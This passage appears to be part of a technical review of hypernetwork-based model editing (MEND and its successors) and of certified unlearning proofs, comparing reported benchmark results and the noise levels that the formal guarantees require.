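The published paper gives two different results for MEND on a batch of 25 edits. The text reports 96% edit success with less than 1% loss of accuracy, while the table reports 89% with a 1.1% loss. The other figures in that passage match the table: 35% for Editable Neural Networks at 25 edits, and 67% for MEND and 11% for Editable Neural Networks at 125. The 96% is probably a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft, so 89% is the safer number to cite.

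MEND performs far better than its rival on large batches, but a third of its edits fail in a batch of 125. This is probably because MEND computes each edit without regard to the other 124, so an edit that would have worked alone can change the layer's output in a way that interferes with the others. Training on batches adapts the editor to some interference, but evidently not enough to prevent it. Drawdown, the loss of accuracy on other questions, barely rises after 25 edits, so a developer who tracked only that measure would miss the growing number of failed edits.

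In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) wrote that existing editors often fail completely after many edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the testing of MEND to 10,000 simultaneous edits on GPT-J.

### Edits that spread too far, and answers nobody looked for

Mitchell and colleagues also reported individual failures. After a T5 model was edited to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico, it also named him as the vice president, an office Mexico does not have. They attribute such errors to the unrelated examples used in training being too easy. The evaluation has the same weakness. Randomly chosen questions will rarely be close enough to an edit to show that it has spread, so edits with a low drawdown could still do a fair amount of damage to neighbouring facts.

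Edits may also spread too little. A model that has learned that Boris Johnson is prime minister should deny that he is a private citizen, but paraphrases made by translation or by trimming a passage can't test for this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the omission and proposed richer test questions. The edit success in these experiments is therefore evidence that edits carry over to rewordings of the same question, but little evidence that the model can reason from the new fact.

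An edit counts as successful when the new answer ranks first, even if the old one is a close second. Mitchell and colleagues did not report how probable the old answer remained, or try to elicit it with prompts designed to do so. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, a paper from November 2026, examines whether old answers can be recovered across several models and editing techniques. Its method, MEMENTO, leaves the edited weights unchanged and learns a signal, supplied through the prompt, that steers the model back towards its earlier answer. The paper concludes that editing may suppress a fact without fully eliminating the means of recovering it. A learned signal might itself supply part of an answer, so the most informative control would be a model that never learned the fact.

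The 2021 experiments also didn't compare edited models with retrained ones, and none of them had a forget set. Retraining T5-XXL would have been very expensive. For BART, it would have been feasible to repeat at least the fine-tuning on zsRE without certain questions and compare the result with an edited model, but Mitchell and colleagues weren't studying unlearning. Their suggestions for future uses of MEND include making toxic text less frequent, relabelling a whole class of images from one example, and stopping a robot from taking particular actions, but not removing training data.

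Mitchell and colleagues also tested a simple editor that stores corrections in a separate memory instead of writing them into the model's weights. It performed strongly on zsRE and FEVER but generally failed on Wikitext. The results on zsRE and FEVER show that an editor can score well without removing anything the model learned from its training data.

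## Later tests with thousands of edits and free text generation

In 2021, MEND's hardest test was a batch of 125 edits to a small model. Researchers have since tested it with up to 20,000 edits on models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, and it failed almost completely. Several newer editors with a related design still worked in the same tests. However, those tests check the new answer token by token, and editors of all kinds do much worse when the model writes its answers freely.

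An editor can compute many edits from the same weights and apply them together as a batch, or it can apply them in sequence, computing each edit from the weights left by the previous one. Corrections and erasure requests arrive over months, so a developer who used an editor for either would need it to work in sequence.

### Ten thousand edits in one batch

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which edits models without a hypernetwork. MEMIT treats a weight matrix as a memory that links an input vector for a subject, such as Michael Jordan, to an output vector that carries facts about him. For each edit, gradient descent finds an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. MEMIT then solves linear equations to find a weight change that produces all the new vectors at once and disturbs the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. It spreads this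 change over several layers.

The comparison with MEND used GPT-J and 10,000 true facts from zsRE. MEND was by far the fastest editor, at 98 seconds. Fine-tuning took 29 minutes, MEMIT took 7.4 hours, and ROME, an older relative of MEMIT that edits one fact at a time, took 12.3 hours. (MEND's 98 seconds leave out the training of its hypernetwork, which came from an earlier study.) The scores are percentages of correct answers:

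| Editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEND lowered GPT-J's accuracy on the questions the edits were meant to fix. Before the edits, the model already answered about a quarter of them correctly.

MEND had almost no effect when it made 10,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements. One edit changes the position of Percy Snow, an American football player, from linebacker to goaltender. An edit succeeds if the model then rates the false answer as more probable than the true one. The model already did this for 15.2% of the edits before any editing, and the figure rose only to 15.7% afterward. Accuracy on similar subjects went from 83.5% to 83.0%, which would suggest excellent locality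 if read without the success rate. MEND had worked well with a single edit, but its performance dropped sharply by the sixth edit and it had stopped working before the thousandth.

The comparison is a little unfair to MEND. In the 2021 experiments, each batch size had its own trained editor, whereas this hypernetwork came from work on single edits. But training MEND on batches of 10,000 edits would have required an enormous amount of memory, so a developer would have faced the same problem.

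### One joint update instead of a sum

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, attribute MEND's trouble with many edits to the way it computes weight changes separately and then adds them up. The changes can partly cancel when the inputs overlap.

Suppose a matrix has a single row, so its output is one number. One edit should raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, and another should lower the output for (1, 1) by 1. Adding (1, 0) to the row would achieve the first edit, and adding (−0.5, −0.5) would achieve the second. Adding both changes the row by (0.5, −0.5), which raises the output for (1, 0) by only 0.5 and leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. Adding (1, −2) instead would satisfy both edits exactly.

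Tan and colleagues' editor, MALMEN, looks for this kind of joint solution. It keeps MEND's hypernetwork but uses it only to work out dⱼ, the change in output that the edit for token j would cause by itself. It then finds the one matrix S that minimises

Σⱼ ‖Suⱼ − dⱼ‖² + λ‖S‖²,

where uⱼ is the input vector for token j. The second term keeps S small and the equations solvable, and MALMEN learns the value of λ. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix U and the desired changes as the columns of D, the solution is S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹. This is close to MEMIT's algebra, except that a trained network supplies the targets.

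MALMEN used the same hypernetwork architecture as MEND but could edit hundreds of times as many facts. Tan and colleagues tested it with up to thousands of facts on four models, the largest being GPT-J, and it outperformed MEMIT. However, they designed it to edit many facts at once, and they warn that a hypernetwork needs retraining after a few successive updates.

### Why edits in sequence fail

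MEND's hypernetwork receives the vectors u, which depends on the weights of the model's earlier layers, and δ, which depends on those of later layers. Each edit changes some of these weights, so the vectors for the next edit differ slightly from those the hypernetwork was trained on. The hypernetwork then returns a slightly worse edit, which moves the weights further from their original state, and the error grows with each edit. New edits can also overwrite old ones, even if each was good when MEND made it.

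Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* that hypernetwork editors tend to fail after about 100 edits. They made 8,000 zsRE edits to each of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in 400 successive batches of 20. After the last batch, all three models edited with MEND scored zero on the edited questions, their paraphrases and unrelated questions. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unedited Llama-3-8B scores about 39% on unrelated questions, so MEND had ruined the model as well as failing to edit it. A test of forgetting that looked only for the old answers would count this as a success, because a ruined model doesn't give those answers either.

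Li, Jiang and their co-authors also tried retraining MEND's hypernetwork for each new edit, which should have solved the problem if the only cause was a mismatch with the current weights. The scores were still zero on Llama and Mistral, and success on Gemma was only 9%. The result isn't conclusive, because the whole process took about six seconds per edit, so the retraining must have been brief. But it suggests that accumulated damage and overwritten edits also matter.

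### Training on whole sequences

RLEdit, the editor that the same paper proposes, trains its hypernetwork on long series of edits. Each edit starts from the weights that the previous one left, and RLEdit records a loss at every step. The loss covers the current edit, several recent edits (older ones count less), locality and the size of the weight change. Training adjusts the hypernetwork only at the end of the series, to reduce the total loss. The paper describes this as reinforcement learning, with a weight change as the action and the negative loss as the reward. Training this way exposes the hypernetwork to altered weights, so it can learn to handle them.

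In the test where MEND scored zero, RLEdit scored 89% on the edited questions and 87% on paraphrases with Llama-3-8B. On the edited questions, it scored 84% with Gemma and 71% with Mistral. Each edit took 0.22 seconds, including a share of the training time. AlphaEdit, an editor similar in type to MEMIT, took about six seconds per edit. It did nearly as well as RLEdit with Llama but scored zero with Mistral.

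Wang and colleagues made the test harder by applying 8,000 edits one at a time. Their editor, HiEdit, adds a second network that uses the gradient vectors for each correction to select half of the available weight matrices to change. This network learns from a reward that compares editing the selected matrices with editing all of them. On Llama-3-8B, HiEdit had almost the same success as RLEdit, 82% against 81%, but higher accuracy on unrelated questions, 48% against 43%. On Gemma, it raised success from 69% to 82%.

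Choosing the right matrices seems to matter mainly for locality. When Wang and colleagues picked matrices at random, success on Llama stayed at 80% to 81%, but accuracy on unrelated questions was only 30% to 34%. These random selections used a version of HiEdit built like MEND, which scored 42% when it chose the matrices itself. Wang and colleagues instead compare them with the 48% from a version built like MALMEN, which overstates the benefit of choosing.

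Wang and colleagues built both RLEdit and HiEdit in the MEND and MALMEN styles. The MEND style did better on average, by 2.3% for RLEdit and 5.0% for HiEdit. For HiEdit, the MEND style had higher success on the edited facts in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the MALMEN style had better locality in all four. A joint solution presumably helps less when edits arrive one at a time, since there are no other facts in the batch to reconcile. MEND's way of transforming gradients thus remains competitive in 2026, provided that the hypernetwork has trained on sequences.

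### Normalisation that keeps up with the edits

MEND rescales its input vectors using the mean and variance of earlier examples. If an editor keeps updating these statistics as new edits arrive, the rescaling can adjust as the model changes. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this lifelong normalisation in *More Edits, More Stable*. When they removed it from RLEdit, MALMEN and another recent editor, UltraEdit, the performance of all three collapsed.

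They also found that earlier edits can help later ones, even though every edit adds some damage. An editor did better on the second half of a sequence when it had already made the edits in the first half than when it started in the middle. Their explanation is that the early edits give the editor a better estimate of the typical gradient, so it can subtract what all edits have in common and keep what is specific to each one.

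Ma and colleagues prove that normalisation combined with a least-squares step like MALMEN's keeps the average size of updates bounded and makes updates for unrelated edits nearly orthogonal, so they interfere little. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly during editing. This assumes a large part of what needs to be shown, because a model that is breaking down would violate it. Their measurements show the change slowing in practice, but the theorem is more useful for explaining how stable editing remains stable than for guaranteeing that it will be stable in the first place.

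Their own editor, StableEdit, initialises the statistics with some preliminary edits, and its normalisation also removes correlations between the entries of the gradient. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B on WikiBigEdit, another collection of facts, its success was 78.9%. Without normalisation, success was 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. Those edits had hardly any effect, whereas MEND's edits wrecked the model.

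UltraEdit and StableEdit have no hypernetwork, so they don't require training an editor first. They put the normalised vectors straight into the least-squares problem. Most of these studies score all edits together after the last one. *UltraEdit* (2025) gives a good reason for this, which is that a score taken right after each edit would include successes that later edits undo.

### Facts that follow from an edit

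A model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister should also answer "What year was the prime minister of the UK born?" correctly. MEND's training doesn't reward this, because its edit loss uses only rewordings of the original question. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaces the rewordings with questions that combine the new fact with something the model already knows. It also computes the gradient on a sentence stating the fact, so the edit no longer has to be a question and an answer. Finally, it changes which layers the editor modifies.

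One test made single edits to a language model with 1 billion parameters. The model wrote up to 20 tokens freely, and another language model judged the answers. On questions whose answer did not appear in the edit, PropMEND scored 22.4%, the same as putting the new fact in the prompt without editing the model. MEMIT scored 12.7%, and MEND scored 8.2%, slightly below the unedited model's 9.2%. When the answer did appear in the edit, MEND scored 64.5%, so it helped the model repeat new information but not reason from it.

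Many of those questions relied on obscure facts that the model might never have known, so Liu and colleagues built a second dataset about invented people and companies with links to well-known things. In one story, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model must name the currency of his country of birth. With a different model of 1.5 billion parameters, PropMEND scored 64.0% on real-world entities and kinds of question that its training had covered. When both were new, it scored 17.7%, compared with 10.9% for MEND and 51.9% for putting the story in the prompt.

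With more training data and a much larger hypernetwork (3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edited), the score on familiar material rose to 98.5%, but the score on new material stayed at 17.8%. The hypernetwork seems to have learned particular kinds of inference rather than a general ability to work out consequences. The choice of training questions accounts for most of the gain over MEND. In a version of PropMEND that takes less compute, switching the training questions back to rewordings cut success from 56.7% to 10.6%.

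### When the model has to write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether editors can correct mistakes that models actually make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each model, they used only the questions it had answered wrongly, which left between 10,000 and 13,000. They tested fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, and GRACE and WISE, which store edits in components added to the model. They ran these methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, except for MEND, which they could not run on Llama-3-8b.

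They compared the usual editing test with a more realistic one. In the usual test, the prompt is exactly the question used for the edit, and the model is given each correct word before it predicts the next (teacher forcing). Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would begin with "Albert". The test counts that word as wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm" and checks whether the model continues with "Conrad". If the model gets the rest right, it scores about two thirds, although a user would never have seen the right name. The test also ends where the correct answer ends, so anything the model would have added doesn't count.

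In the realistic test, the prompt includes task instructions. The model continues from its own output and ends the answer itself, and another language model judges whether the whole answer is correct.

With single edits to Llama-2 on QAEdit, MEND scored 94% on the usual test and 33% on the realistic one. On the realistic test, fine-tuning scored 61%, ROME 59%, MEMIT 55%, WISE 22% and GRACE 1%. The six methods averaged 38.5%, or about 46% without GRACE. MEND did better on Mistral, where its score fell from 90% to 54%, close to the best editors. Scores fell just as much on older benchmarks, so the QAEdit questions were not the main cause of the drop. On zsRE, MEND fell from 97% to 29% with Llama-2 and from 98% to 72% with Mistral.

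Yang and colleagues then changed the features of the test separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged as a series in which each row keeps the changes above it:

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
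| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judged by a language model | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Edited models often give the right answer and then repeat it, change the subject or contradict themselves. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one answered "April 1st" and added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". Users still get a bad answer in such cases, but one could fairly argue that the model has learned the new fact and has only lost the ability to stop after stating it. On that reading, ROME's success would be closer to 78% than 56%, though the other changes alone lower it by 20 points.

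The editors did far worse with sequential edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time, MEND scored zero on both edited and unrelated questions, for both models and in both tests. Editing in batches of up to 16 didn't help. In the realistic test, the average success of all the editors was 9.3%. Fine-tuning averaged 40%, and the others averaged about 3%. Fine-tuning wasn't a real solution, though, because its accuracy on unrelated questions was between 0.4% and 20%. GRACE preserved the unrelated answers perfectly but got only about 2% of the edits right.

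The newer editors address only part of this criticism. PropMEND was tested on free generation, with a language model as judge, but only with single edits to small models. RLEdit and HiEdit handle long sequences of edits, but Wang and colleagues explain that the zsRE measure used for both checks the top-ranked token at each position of the target answer. This check can't show whether a model would stop after giving the right answer.

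HiEdit's score on CounterFact was much lower under a stricter measure. After 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it scored 67% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and 32% when the new answer had to consist of the model's top-ranked tokens.

### Hypernetwork editing in 2026

Ma and colleagues compared current methods after 20,000 zsRE edits, applied in batches of 100. The comparison shows how many edits these methods can handle. Each cell gives the percentage success on the edited questions, then the percentage accuracy on unrelated ones.

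| Editor | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 / 48.1 | 36.8 / 38.9 | 27.2 / 27.3 |
| MEND | 3.3 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 0.2 |
| MALMEN | 1.2 / 0.0 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 71.6 / 30.7 | 91.1 / 41.4 | 72.7 / 21.8 |
| UltraEdit | 85.3 / 47.4 | 90.1 / 49.5 | 78.0 / 27.1 |
| StableEdit | 87.4 / 50.3 | 90.6 / 48.2 | 82.1 / 31.5 |

RLEdit is the only hypernetwork editor that still works, and on Mistral it reduces the model's accuracy on unrelated questions by more than a third. The editors without a hypernetwork match or beat it on most of these measures. They are also faster: on Llama, UltraEdit takes 0.07 seconds per edit and RLEdit takes 0.22. At 500,000 edits, Ma and colleagues report results only for UltraEdit and StableEdit, which scored between 66% and 75% on the edited facts in WikiBigEdit. The case for training a hypernetwork is therefore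 weaker than in 2021, at least for storing large numbers of separate facts. PropMEND suggests that a trained editor may still be useful for teaching a model the consequences of an edit, if it can be made to generalise.

Editing has advanced much further in the number of edits than in the size of the model or the realism of the scoring. The longest sequences of edits used models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, smaller than the 11-billion-parameter T5 that MEND edited in 2021. The largest model MEMIT edited was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters.

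## What the proofs of certified unlearning guarantee

A certificate of unlearning covers a model's weights and therefore anything computed from them, including answers to prompts nobody has tried, whereas editing benchmarks check answers to particular questions. Such a certificate needs little random noise for simple convex models. For neural networks, the simplest formulas for the most general method can require noise hundreds of times larger than the weights.

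### The formal definition

An unlearning procedure U takes a trained model, its training data and a forget set, and returns new weights. The definition compares the distribution of its results with that of a second procedure, Ā, which receives only the retain set. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if there is an Ā such that, for every forget set and every set S of possible weights,

Pr[U's result is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Ā's result is in S] + δ,

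and the same inequality holds with U and Ā swapped.

S can be the set of models with any chosen property, such as completing the page with Anna Berg's old address word for word. Suppose 1% of the models from Ā do this. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so at most 2.7% of the unlearned models can do it, plus the small allowance δ. S can also be the set of models that some test flags as trained on the page. If a tester receives a model from U or Ā with equal odds, no test can identify the source correctly more than about 73% of the time at ε = 1. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

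At ε = 100, e^ε is about 3 × 10⁴³. Something that happens to one in 10⁴³ models from Ā could then happen to every unlearned model, so the certificate rules out almost nothing. A large ε isn't evidence that a model leaks, since the method may remove far more than anyone can prove.

The guarantee still holds after further training on the retain set, because that training adds no information about the forget set. A developer can therefore repair a noisy model with ordinary fine-tuning. But the definition covers only the new model. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) points out that someone with both the old and new models may be able to infer the deleted data by comparing them, even if the developer retrained from scratch.

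### The comparison need not be plain retraining

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) use the training procedure as Ā, so the unlearned model must resemble a retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues define Ā as retraining on the retain set and then applying the unlearning procedure, including its noise, to the retrained model. Ā is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run it.

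The choice of Ā affects what the certificate means. A procedure that overwrites every weight with random numbers meets the definition under the Ā of Koloskova and colleagues, but not under plain retraining, which normally produces a working model. The looser comparison is enough for privacy, because neither version of Ā uses the forget set, but it does not guarantee that the unlearned model will behave like a retrained one.

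Several other definitions fall in between. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) compares it with a retrained model, but its training procedure ends by adding noise to the weights.

### Newton steps for convex losses

A convex loss is bowl-shaped. With a penalty on large weights, it has exactly one lowest point, and training can find it. Logistic regression, a classifier based on a weighted sum of its inputs, has a convex loss. The retrained model is then the lowest point for the retain set, and unlearning means moving there from the lowest point for all the data.

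Guo and colleagues make this move with Newton's method, which treats the loss around the current weights as a parabola and jumps to the parabola's lowest point. At the trained weights w*, the gradient over all the data is zero. If the unwanted example contributes Δ to that gradient, the gradient over the remaining data must be −Δ. The update is

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature.

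Suppose the model is a single number w, the data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss is the sum of squared differences between w and the data. Training gives the mean, 5. At w = 5, the derivative of the loss over 2 and 4 alone is 2(5 − 2) + 2(5 − 4) = 8, and the second derivative is 4. Removing the 9 means subtracting 8/4 = 2 from 5, which gives 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The answer is exact because a squared loss is a parabola. For such losses, Guo and colleagues get ε = 0 without any noise.

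The loss for logistic regression is only approximately a parabola, so the step slightly misses the new lowest point and leaves a small gradient. If no input vector is longer than 1, the length of this gradient is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01.

A small error in the weights can still reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which each weight depends on only one training example. Retraining without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero. An approximate method might leave it at 0.0001, and anyone who sees that number knows that the example was once in the training data.

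To hide the error left by approximate removal, the developer adds a random term bᵀw to the loss during training. A model that leaves a gradient of u when the random vector is b would exactly minimize the loss if the vector were b − u. Since outsiders don't know b, and b − u was almost as likely, they can't reliably tell whether the model comes from approximate removal or exact retraining. The amount of noise limits the total error allowed. If b has a standard deviation of σ, the limit at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 is about 0.23σ. Each removal adds to the total, and the developer must retrain once it reaches the limit. On a scene-recognition task with a million images, a model could support over 10,000 removals if the developer accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

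Guo and colleagues can compute a bound on the error for each removal. In their handwriting experiment, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, but still far above the true error. Oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than typical ones because they had influenced the model more. This is bad for privacy because unusual records are often the easiest to trace to a person.

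Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh proposed a similar Newton step in 2021 but added the noise to the updated weights. He et al. describe how this works for a batch of deletions. The developer saves the trained weights and the Hessian. When a deletion request arrives, the developer uses these and the forget set to compute the step, without training on the retain set again.

Neither version can handle a whole language model. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. MEND avoids a similar problem with gradients by using their rank-1 structure, but a Hessian generally has no such simple form. Neural networks also have non-convex losses with many minima, so there is no single minimum for the update to move toward.

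Guo and colleagues therefore apply the method only to a network's last layer. If the earlier layers learned only from public data that nobody will ask to remove, the certificate covers the whole model. Otherwise, the earlier layers need differentially private training, which adds enough noise to limit the influence of any single example. The ε for the whole model is then the sum of the ε values for the two parts.

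### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues dropped the assumptions about the loss. Their method, which has two variants, continues training on the retain set, limits how far the model can move and adds Gaussian noise at every step.

In gradient clipping, the first step shrinks the whole weight vector to a length of at most C₀. Each later step is

x_new = x − γ(clip(g, C₁) + λx) + noise,

where g is the gradient on some of the retained data, γ is the learning rate and λ is a regularisation strength that pulls the weights towards zero. Clipping shortens g to length C₁ if it is longer and otherwise leaves it alone. The noise has a standard deviation of σ in every weight.

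The proof follows two imaginary runs of this process. One starts from the model trained on all the data and the other from a retrained model. After the initial clipping, they are at most 2C₀ apart. Both use the same retained data, and each step can push them at most 2γC₁ further apart, because neither clipped gradient is longer than C₁. The noise gradually hides the distance between the runs. Hiding a distance a in one step adds an amount proportional to a²/σ² to the privacy loss, so it is cheaper to hide the distance in small pieces. A distance of 10 costs 100 units if one step hides it all, but only 10 units if ten steps each hide a distance of 1. Without regularisation, the required noise over T steps is

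σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

More steps reduce the noise per step until T reaches C₀/(γC₁). After that, the extra distance from the gradients outweighs the benefit.

Model clipping instead shortens the updated weight vector to a length of at most C₂ at every step, then adds noise. However far apart the two runs' weights were, clipping brings them within 2C₂ of each other, and the noise makes their possible results overlap. Each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1 and leaves ε unchanged. With ε = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 2C₂ per weight, this factor is about 0.127, so six steps bring δ below 0.00001 even if the starting models were completely distinguishable. With a standard deviation of C₂, the factor is 0.51 and it takes 18 steps.

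Neither proof needs a convex or smooth loss. A loss is smooth if changing the model's weights changes the gradient by at most a constant L times the distance the weights moved. Networks with sharp kinks, such as those that use ReLU, don't meet this condition. Earlier proofs for non-convex losses required smoothness, and most also required the developer to know L. Some also assumed a unique best model or a particular way of training. Noisy fine-tuning can start from a model trained by any algorithm, but the noisy steps must use plain stochastic gradient descent.

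The method needs the retain set, which a developer may no longer have. Hu and colleagues raise this problem for models that learn a series of tasks over time. Hessian-based methods can relax the requirement, but Hu and colleagues report that existing ones handle only isolated, one-time requests.

Neither variant's noise formula includes the size of the forget set. This is a major advantage over differentially private training, where the guarantee weakens with each additional example to be removed. To remove 5,000 examples with a total ε of 1, private training would need an ε of 0.0002 for each example. But noisy fine-tuning also requires as much noise to forget one web page as to forget half the training data.

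### How much noise the formulas require

The simplest certified method clips the weights once and adds all the noise at once. The noise has variance 8C₀² ln(1.25/δ)/ε², where C₀ is the weight limit. With C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, its standard deviation is about 194 per weight. With the same values, a gradient limit C₁ of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, gradient clipping without regularisation does best with 20/(0.01 × 10) = 200 steps, and each step needs noise of about 29.

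The limit of 20 applies to the length of the whole weight vector. In a network with 20,000 weights, about the size of the one Koloskova and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a typical weight in a vector of length 20 is 20/√20,000, or about 0.14. The one-shot noise is about 1,400 times as large as this typical weight, and the noise in a single step of gradient clipping is about 200 times as large.

The total noise in this example is greater with gradient clipping. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 200 steps the noise in each weight is about 29 × √200, or 407. Gradient steps can't undo this because each one moves the whole vector by at most 0.1, while the noise in the same step moves it by about 4,000.

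Regularisation helps greatly because it shrinks the distance between the two runs, so less noise is needed to hide it. With λ = 50 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step halves the weights, along with any noise from earlier steps. After 11 steps, the initial distance of 40 has shrunk to 0.02, and the gradients add at most 0.4.

The proof can also give a more precise bound on the privacy loss than the closed formula, whose derivation rounds up by large amounts. The proof first bounds the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and then converts this bound into an ε and a δ.

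| Calculation, with the limits above | Steps | Noise per weight and step |
|---|---|---|
| All noise at once | 1 | 194 |
| Gradient clipping, no regularisation | 200 | 29 |
| Gradient clipping, λ = 50, closed formula | 11 | 4.3 |
| Gradient clipping, λ = 50, finer accounting | 11 | 1.8 |
| Noise listed for the CIFAR-10 experiment | 11 | 0.26 |

The listed noise is about seven times smaller than even the finer accounting allows, apparently because two meanings of ε were mixed up. The listed value, 0.25679, matches the appendix formula to the last digit if ε = 1 describes the Rényi divergence and is not converted to an (ε, δ) guarantee. Other values in the list also match on this reading. After the standard conversion at δ = 0.00001, this much noise still certifies an ε of about 7.8, or about 7.1 with a more precise conversion, which is a much weaker guarantee than the stated ε of 1.

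The noise is also lower because the method has already removed almost everything the noise would have to hide. Eleven halvings shrink the original weights to 1/2,048 of their size, so a vector of length 20 shrinks to about 0.01. Even at the listed noise level, the accumulated noise in a network with 20,000 weights has a length of about 42. Koloskova and colleagues describe the result as a new starting point for ordinary fine-tuning that keeps some information from the old model, but by these numbers it can't keep much.

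### Rewind-to-delete

Mu and Klabjan save a checkpoint K steps before the end of the T training steps. To unlearn, they return to the checkpoint, train for K steps on the retain set and add noise to the final weights. If the developer saved no checkpoint, the method can work backwards from the final model, as long as the learning rate is below 1/L.

The required noise is proportional to m/n, the share of the training data in the forget set, so forgetting one page takes less noise than forgetting a thousand. The noise falls to zero when K equals T, which is a full retrain. Noisy fine-tuning lacks both of these sensible properties.

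However, the proof requires a smooth loss, and the noise can grow exponentially with L and the length of training. If the learning rate times L is 0.1, training takes 1,000 steps and the forget set is tiny, the relevant factor in the noise formula is about 10⁴¹ whether the developer rewinds 50% or 99% of the training. The formula gives a usable amount of noise only for short training runs or very small learning rates.

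The experiments also depart from the theorem. Mu and Klabjan prove their result for gradients computed on the whole dataset, but they train with large batches and estimate L by sampling, which leads to too little noise if they underestimate L.

### Noise and the number of weights

If every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d, where d is the number of weights. This becomes a problem for large models if σ doesn't fall as d grows and the useful part of the model must fit within a fixed clipping limit. Noise of 0.26 per weight has a length of about 36 in a model with 20,000 weights. In an 11-billion-parameter model, such as the largest one that MEND edited in 2021, the same noise per weight would have a length of about 27,000.

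Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their method. Dolgova and Stich add that the proof for gradient clipping requires a minimum noise level, which no number of steps can reduce. For the unregularised example above, the minimum is about 28, so the closed formula's 29 is close to the lowest the proof allows. They stress that this bound applies to one proof technique, so a different analysis or algorithm might need less noise. Their own method leaves σ unchanged but adds noise to only one block of weights at a time.

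The total length of the noise does not grow with √d in every certified method, because the first premise can fail. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies convex models in which the number of training examples grows along with the number of weights, p. The error after one Newton step shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, and a second step reduces it to the order of 1/p^1.5. If σ is proportional to the error, then as p grows, the total length of the noise stays constant with one step and shrinks with two. For neural networks, it is an open question whether anyone can prove that the trained and retrained models are similarly close.

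The length of the noise vector is also an imperfect predictor of how much the noise reduces accuracy. A network's accuracy may barely change after large weight changes in some directions but drop after small ones in others, so only an experiment can determine how much a given amount of noise reduces it.

### Guarantees that cover every starting point

The proof for gradient clipping assumes nothing about the two starting models except that both fit within the weight limit. The guarantee therefore also holds if one of them is a random, untrained network. Dolgova and Stich argue that a method with such a guarantee can't be both reliably accurate and much faster than retraining. Their argument has four premises:

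1. The guarantee applies to every pair of starting points.
2. The developer fixes the number of steps in advance, whatever the starting weights.
3. Starting from the trained model, the method reaches a certain accuracy with high probability in far fewer steps than retraining needs.
4. Retraining to the same accuracy with a slightly lower probability of success would take about as long.

Suppose the third premise holds and the method fails to reach the target accuracy only 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the first two premises imply that it would fail at most about 2.7% of the time if it started from an untrained network. The developer could then train a good model from scratch in the same small number of steps. By the fourth premise, this contradicts the assumption that retraining takes much longer.

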